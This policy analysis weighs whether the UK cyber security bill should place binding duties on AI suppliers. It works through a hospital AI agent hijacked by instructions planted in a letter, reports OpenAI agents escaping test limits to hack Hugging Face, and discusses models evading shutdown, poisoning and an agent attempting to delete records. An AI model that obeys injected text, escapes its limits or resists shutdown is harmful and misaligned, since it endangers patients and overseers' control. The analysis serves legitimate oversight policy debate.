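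Under the Bill as introduced, most of the legal burden falls on the hospital. The data centre worked normally throughout, so its operator has nothing to report. The application firm is too small to count as a cloud or managed service provider. A regulator could designate it, but an agent used in one hospital probably does not matter enough to the economy or daily life. If forty hospitals used the same agent, the case for designation would be much stronger. Without designation, the hospital would have to rely on its contract with the firm and on data protection law.

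The Bill is harder to apply to the American developer. The developer sells to the application firm, not directly to the hospital, so it does not meet the test for a critical supplier. Designating the application firm would probably not change this. If the developer's service counts as cloud computing, the developer must secure it, but nobody broke into its servers. The attack worked because the model followed instructions in a letter, so the developer could argue that its own service suffered no reportable incident.

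The new clause could help most at this point. Investigators need to know whether the model was unusually easy to deceive or the application firm gave the agent too much freedom. The developer and the firm each hold part of the evidence, and the hospital may have no contractual right to either part. A power to require tests could let investigators find out, though it would not by itself compensate the hospital or its patients.

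If the firm replaces the American model with an open-weight one, which it downloads for free and runs on rented servers, the firm controls the model and takes on more of the work of protecting, updating and monitoring it. Under the Code, the model's developer is still expected to document its work and publish a hash so that others can check the file. The duties of the hospital and the data centre operator stay the same.

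The Bill as introduced would almost certainly not bind the open-weight developer in this case, because the developer provides no continuing service to anyone involved. The new clause might still let ministers demand tests of the published model, but the developer has no logs from the hospital and cannot correct or withdraw the firm's copy. If the developer also has no business in the UK, sanctions would be hard to enforce. In an emergency, ministers would do better to use their powers over the hospital, which can switch the agent off.

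## How strong are the arguments for binding duties and for voluntary codes?

In July 2026 parliamentarians complained that the Bill had an "AI-shaped hole in it" (Howse, *UK cyber bill ignores threats from AI, lawmakers warn*, 2026). Peers tried to address this at the Lords committee stage in early September.

### What the peers proposed and why the minister refused

Baroness Kidron wanted to add AI products to the digital services that the Bill regulates and to set red lines for those products. Providers would have to show that their products could not, for example, evade human shutdown or substantially speed up sophisticated attacks on critical infrastructure. AISI would have to assess and approve each product before anyone could offer it in the UK.

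The explanatory note, published by UK Parliament, describes the red lines as a minimum for "certain frontier AI products and services", but their wording is much broader and would cover every AI product that counts as a relevant digital service. AISI, which has just over 100 technical specialists according to Narayan, would have to approve ordinary business software as well as the most powerful models. The test is also very demanding, because if AISI's staff try and fail to make a model help with an attack, they have shown only that their own attempts did not work.

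Lord Clement-Jones, with Kidron's support, proposed "last-resort" powers to shut down data centres or widely used AI systems. Ministers could use them only when an AI system had helped to cause a security or operational failure that posed a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption to essential services. They would have to report to Parliament within seven days. Data centre operators and AI providers would have to install the equipment needed to obey an order and rehearse using it. Failure to do so would be a crime punishable by up to two years in prison.

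Such a power could stop an AI agent running out of control on known servers. It would not reach copies of a model that people had already downloaded. If forty hospitals relied on the model, switching it off would disrupt care. Kelly also reported the criticism that a kill switch does nothing about British firms' reliance on foreign technology.

Baroness Lloyd of Effra refused to bring AI suppliers as a category into the Bill. According to Hansard, the official report of debates, she argued that the Bill regulates critical organisations whatever technology they use, and that imposing duties on developers would not stop hostile users. She also pointed out that AISI's testing and the Code already exist.

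The argument about technology works well for the hospital, which must manage the risks to its systems whether or not a product counts as AI, but less well for suppliers. The Bill already singles out managed service providers and data centres, partly because so many organisations depend on them and cannot secure those services themselves, and the same could be true of model developers. To avoid defining AI, Lord Birt proposed regulating providers of software and digital platforms generally, but that would cover far more firms.

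The argument about hostile users is about cyber risk from AI. A duty to protect models from poisoning or theft would make AI more secure even if criminals ignored it. It would also hinder some criminals, because a thief who copies a model can run it without the developer's safeguards.

### The case for binding duties

A buyer usually cannot inspect the model it depends on. A hospital, for example, can test whether its AI assistant writes accurate letters, but it cannot check the training data or see who has access to the model's weights. The Joint Committee on Human Rights argued that those best able to prevent harm should be responsible for preventing it. If a model is poisoned, the developer is usually the one best able to prevent the harm.

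Supporters of a voluntary approach can reply that buyers rely on experts to check many things they cannot check themselves, and that they could rely on a certificate against EN 304 223 for AI. This reply is fair if a common test exists and large developers agree to take it. But a law would not make models easy to inspect either. Regulators could check whether a developer restricts access to its weights and keeps records of its data much more easily than whether a model contains a hidden backdoor. The argument therefore supports duties to follow good security practices better than it supports a duty to guarantee a secure model.

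Many essential services may also depend on one supplier. Suppose sixty hospitals buy assistants from six application firms, all of which use the same American model. One flaw in the model could affect all sixty, even though each hospital may think it chose its supplier independently. No hospital has much reason to pay for a thorough check that would mostly benefit the other fifty-nine.

There is some evidence of this kind of concentration in cloud computing. An MP told the Bill committee in February that at least 70% of government cloud procurement goes to three large American companies, according to Parallel Parliament. That figure does not measure how many services depend on each AI model, and cloud providers of that size already have duties under the NIS Regulations. Ministers can also cite the power to designate critical suppliers, but it would not cover the developer in the example,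 which sells only to the application firms.

The argument about voluntary cooperation mainly concerns the most powerful models. In *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026), MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety. They concluded that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see new models before release, that companies will disclose incidents, or that action will follow when a company and the government disagree about whether a model is safe. They recommended filling these gaps, including by giving the government statutory powers to obtain access to models.

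Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, also warned that AISI's access was under threat because it depended on companies' goodwill. They still judged AISI highly effective and said its pre-release tests had found dozens of vulnerabilities. Cooperation has therefore produced useful results so far. A legal power might even make companies less open, if their lawyers began to supply only what the law required. But the government could keep the voluntary arrangement and use a legal power only when a company refused access.

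In July, several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, asked in a letter to Narayan what reporting requirements applied and whether voluntary commitments were still enough (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). The incident shows why disclosure matters, because a developer's failure can harm an organisation that never bought its product and so has no contract with it. It does not prove that companies hide such events, since it became public without a UK reporting law.

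### The case for a voluntary code

Supporters of voluntary codes argue that AI changes too quickly for Parliament to regulate in detail. In TheyWorkForYou's *Examination of Witnesses*, a witness told MPs in February that it was sensible to keep detailed AI provisions out of the Bill and let a code of practice evolve. The Bill's history supports this view. Martin says it has been in development for more than five years. A list of AI attacks written at the start would have missed most of today's risks from agents.

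A law can set a general duty without listing specific attacks. The NIS Regulations require "appropriate and proportionate" measures, and regulators can change what they expect as technology changes. Voluntary documents can also become outdated, as DSIT's delay in updating the Code shows. The speed of technological change is a good reason to keep technical detail out of an Act, but a weak reason to reject any binding duty.

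Businesses also worry about uncertainty and cost. The trade association techUK supports the Bill's aims but objects that it leaves too much to secondary legislation and guidance. techUK's members want to know who will be in scope and what they must do. This objection conflicts with the argument for flexibility, because leaving details until later lets the rules keep up with AI. Ministers could reduce the conflict by putting the list of regulated firms and their basic duties in the Act and leaving technical methods to a code.

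Some peers who wanted stronger powers over AI also wanted clearer limits elsewhere. Clement-Jones proposed excluding consultants, ordinary software support and help desks from the definition of a managed service unless they had privileged access to a customer's systems. A similar limit could exempt a firm whose application only drafts text but still cover one whose AI agent can change hospital records.

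Most leading developers are based abroad. On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, argued that this limited what British legislation could achieve, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). UK law can still apply to foreign-owned companies. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that digital and managed service providers based abroad would have to register with the Information Commissioner and appoint a UK representative. Regulators could demand documents held overseas but could inspect only premises and equipment in the UK. These powers, like fines, would do little against a company with no British business.

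Open-weight models are harder to regulate. *Guardrails for growth* warns that Chinese developers are releasing more of them, and that they are easy to adopt and difficult to control after release. If the hospital's application firm downloads such a model, the developer may not know that the firm exists. But a voluntary code has no more power over that developer than a law does. This is a reason to put duties on the firm that runs the model, which the law can reach, and to test powerful models before release. On 5 December, Blaise Metreweli, the head of the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6), called for developers to give independent researchers access to models, including open-weight ones, before release.

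### Would new rules delay access to AI?

Reynolds also warned that testing requirements that Britain imposed alone could restrict its access to foreign technology, including technology it needs to defend itself. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), provides some evidence about this risk. It examined 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026, comparing UK and EU release dates with those in the United States. The companies delayed or withheld 7% of releases in the UK and 11% in the EU.

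The researchers tentatively identified regulation as the main cause of 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases in their data, but they had to infer companies' reasons from public sources. The main obstacle was data protection law, particularly rules on training models with personal data. They found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had caused any delays. But the Act's rules for general-purpose models applied for only the last ten months of the study, and the EU could not yet enforce them.

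The consequences for the UK were modest. British users never had to wait for the model that ranked highest on a common index of capabilities. In the EU, the web version of Claude 3 Opus arrived 71 days late while it was the top model, although software developers could use it immediately. Delays became less common, and there were none for publicly released models in the first five months of 2026. US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw two models, and the researchers suggest that American national security policy may now be a bigger obstacle than European regulation.

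This evidence supports Reynolds's general claim that regulation can delay releases, but it has little bearing on cyber-security duties. Requiring AISI to approve each product would delay launches, especially if AISI lacked staff, but requiring suppliers to keep logs or report incidents need not. Metreweli contrasted AISI's £80 million annual budget with more than £2 trillion of worldwide spending on AI. The comparison exaggerates the shortfall, because most of that spending is on things AISI would not need to test, but a compulsory approval system would clearly need many more testers.

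### The precedent of connected devices

The UK has already turned one voluntary cyber-security code into law. In October 2018 the government published a code of 13 guidelines for connected consumer devices. ETSI turned it into a technical specification in 2019 and a European standard, EN 303 645, in 2020. Parliament then passed the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022, whose security duties took effect on 29 April 2024, five and a half years after the code appeared.

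Voluntary uptake had been slow. The IoT Security Foundation, an industry body, surveyed several hundred manufacturers around the world to see whether they gave the public a way to report security flaws, which was one of the code's three priority guidelines. Only 9.7% did in 2018, rising to 13.3% in 2019 and 27.1% in 2022. Some of the later increase may be due to the government's announcement in January 2020 that it would make the guideline compulsory by law. The survey covers only one guideline and includes companies that did not sell in the UK, but it is fairly strong evidence that publishing a code did not persuade most manufacturers to take even a cheap and simple step.

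Parliament made only the code's three priority guidelines compulsory, those on default passwords, reporting flaws and security updates. An inspector can check all three from the product and the manufacturer's website. A comparable law for AI could start by requiring a published way to report flaws and a cryptographic hash for each model released, both of which are already in the AI Code.

AI services differ from cameras in several ways that weaken the comparison. The regulator can order a camera's importer or retailer to stop selling it in Britain, but an AI service may reach customers directly from servers abroad. A default password is the same weakness in every copy of a product, whereas an AI agent may be safe in one hospital and dangerous in another that gave it more permissions. Many AI buyers are businesses that can negotiate contracts, unlike consumers buying cameras, though a hospital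 dealing with a large model developer has little more bargaining power than those consumers do.

The timetable is also a poor model. If AI took as long to move from a code to enforceable law, duties would not take effect until mid-2030.

### What the EU requires

The EU has already chosen binding duties for some AI suppliers. The AI Act regulates AI according to how it is used and how powerful it is, and the Cyber Resilience Act covers most hardware and software products that connect to a device or network. The table shows the main security duties and their dates.

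| EU law | Who must comply | Main security duties | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act: most powerful general-purpose models | Model developers | Test the model, protect it and its servers, report serious incidents | In force since August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 |
| AI Act: high-risk systems | Mainly the firm that supplies the system | Resist attacks such as data poisoning | December 2027 for most listed uses, postponed from August 2026 |
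| Cyber Resilience Act: reporting | Manufacturers of connected products | Report exploited flaws and severe incidents, first within 24 hours | Since 11 September 2026 |
| Cyber Resilience Act: product security | Manufacturers of connected products | Design products securely and provide security updates | 11 December 2027 |

These laws apply to UK firms that sell in the EU. If the British application firm sold its assistant to an Irish hospital as software to install, it would already have to report exploited flaws under the Cyber Resilience Act. If the hospital used the assistant only through a website, that Act would probably not apply. A tool that drafts letters is unlikely to count as high-risk under the AI Act, but one that decides which emergency patients to treat first would. The same small firm could therefore have very different duties for two of its products.

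UK duties similar to the EU's would add little cost for firms that sell in both markets, because those firms must do most of the work anyway. Different UK duties could make them produce two sets of evidence. Firms that sell only in the UK would bear more of the new cost. In Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (First sitting) Debate* (2026), the Liberal Democrat MP Freddie van Mierlo asked an industry witness whether departing from EU law would make trade with Europe harder.

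British customers may benefit from the EU's rules without any change in UK law, since a supplier is unlikely to build a less secure version just for them. But a UK regulator cannot enforce those rules, and a supplier that avoids the EU market can ignore them. There is also little evidence yet on whether the EU's duties prevent attacks, because its enforcement powers over general-purpose models are only four months old and most of the other duties do not yet apply.

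### Between a code and a full set of duties

Parliament could put duties on buyers only. This is close to the Bill as introduced, and the possible ban on risky vendors that Woollacott reported would extend the same approach. The advantage is that a regulator can always give orders to a British hospital, wherever the model comes from. But the hospital still cannot inspect the model. The government could help by requiring all essential services to put the same parts of EN 304 223 into their contracts. A developer can easily refuse one hospital, but would find it harder to refuse the whole health service and every power company. If it refused anyway, the services would have to do without its model.

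The law could instead require AI suppliers only to report incidents. This would cost less than a full set of security duties and would not delay new products. The government's October clause is a partial step towards this. Reports could help a regulator notice that six hospitals had suffered the same attack through six different application firms. They would not prevent the first attack, though, and a supplier that monitors its systems badly would have less to report than a careful one.

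Baroness Neville-Jones proposed narrowing the Bill's definition of a reportable incident from an event "capable of having" a harmful effect to one "likely to have" it. This would save firms from reporting trivial events, but it could also exclude some of the near misses that investigators would most like to study, such as an agent that tried to delete patient records and failed only because someone had limited its permissions.

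Regulators could instead designate AI suppliers case by case. Kidron proposed letting AISI or the Information Commission (the successor to the Information Commissioner's Office) remove the small-firm exemption from a digital service that posed a disproportionate risk. Designation puts duties where failure would do most damage and leaves most small firms exempt. For this to work with AI, Parliament would need to let regulators designate indirect suppliers, such as the developer behind the six application firms, and regulators would need to know which models essential services use. A health regulator that oversees only hospitals might not know that the same model supports the electricity grid.

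Ministers could put the main requirements of EN 304 223 into the Bill's statutory code, which would give them some legal force without making every provision compulsory. A regulated firm could still use another method but would need a good explanation if something went wrong. This would keep much of the flexibility that supporters of voluntary codes value, but it would affect AI suppliers directly only if the Bill regulated them. Phrases such as "where possible" would also need tightening before a regulator could enforce them consistently.

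A code that ministers can change quickly also gives Parliament less control. In UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee*, Clement-Jones proposed removing a power that would let ministers use regulations to change how they must consult on a code and how Parliament scrutinises it. Without that power, ministers could still update the technical advice, but they would need a new Act to weaken those checks.
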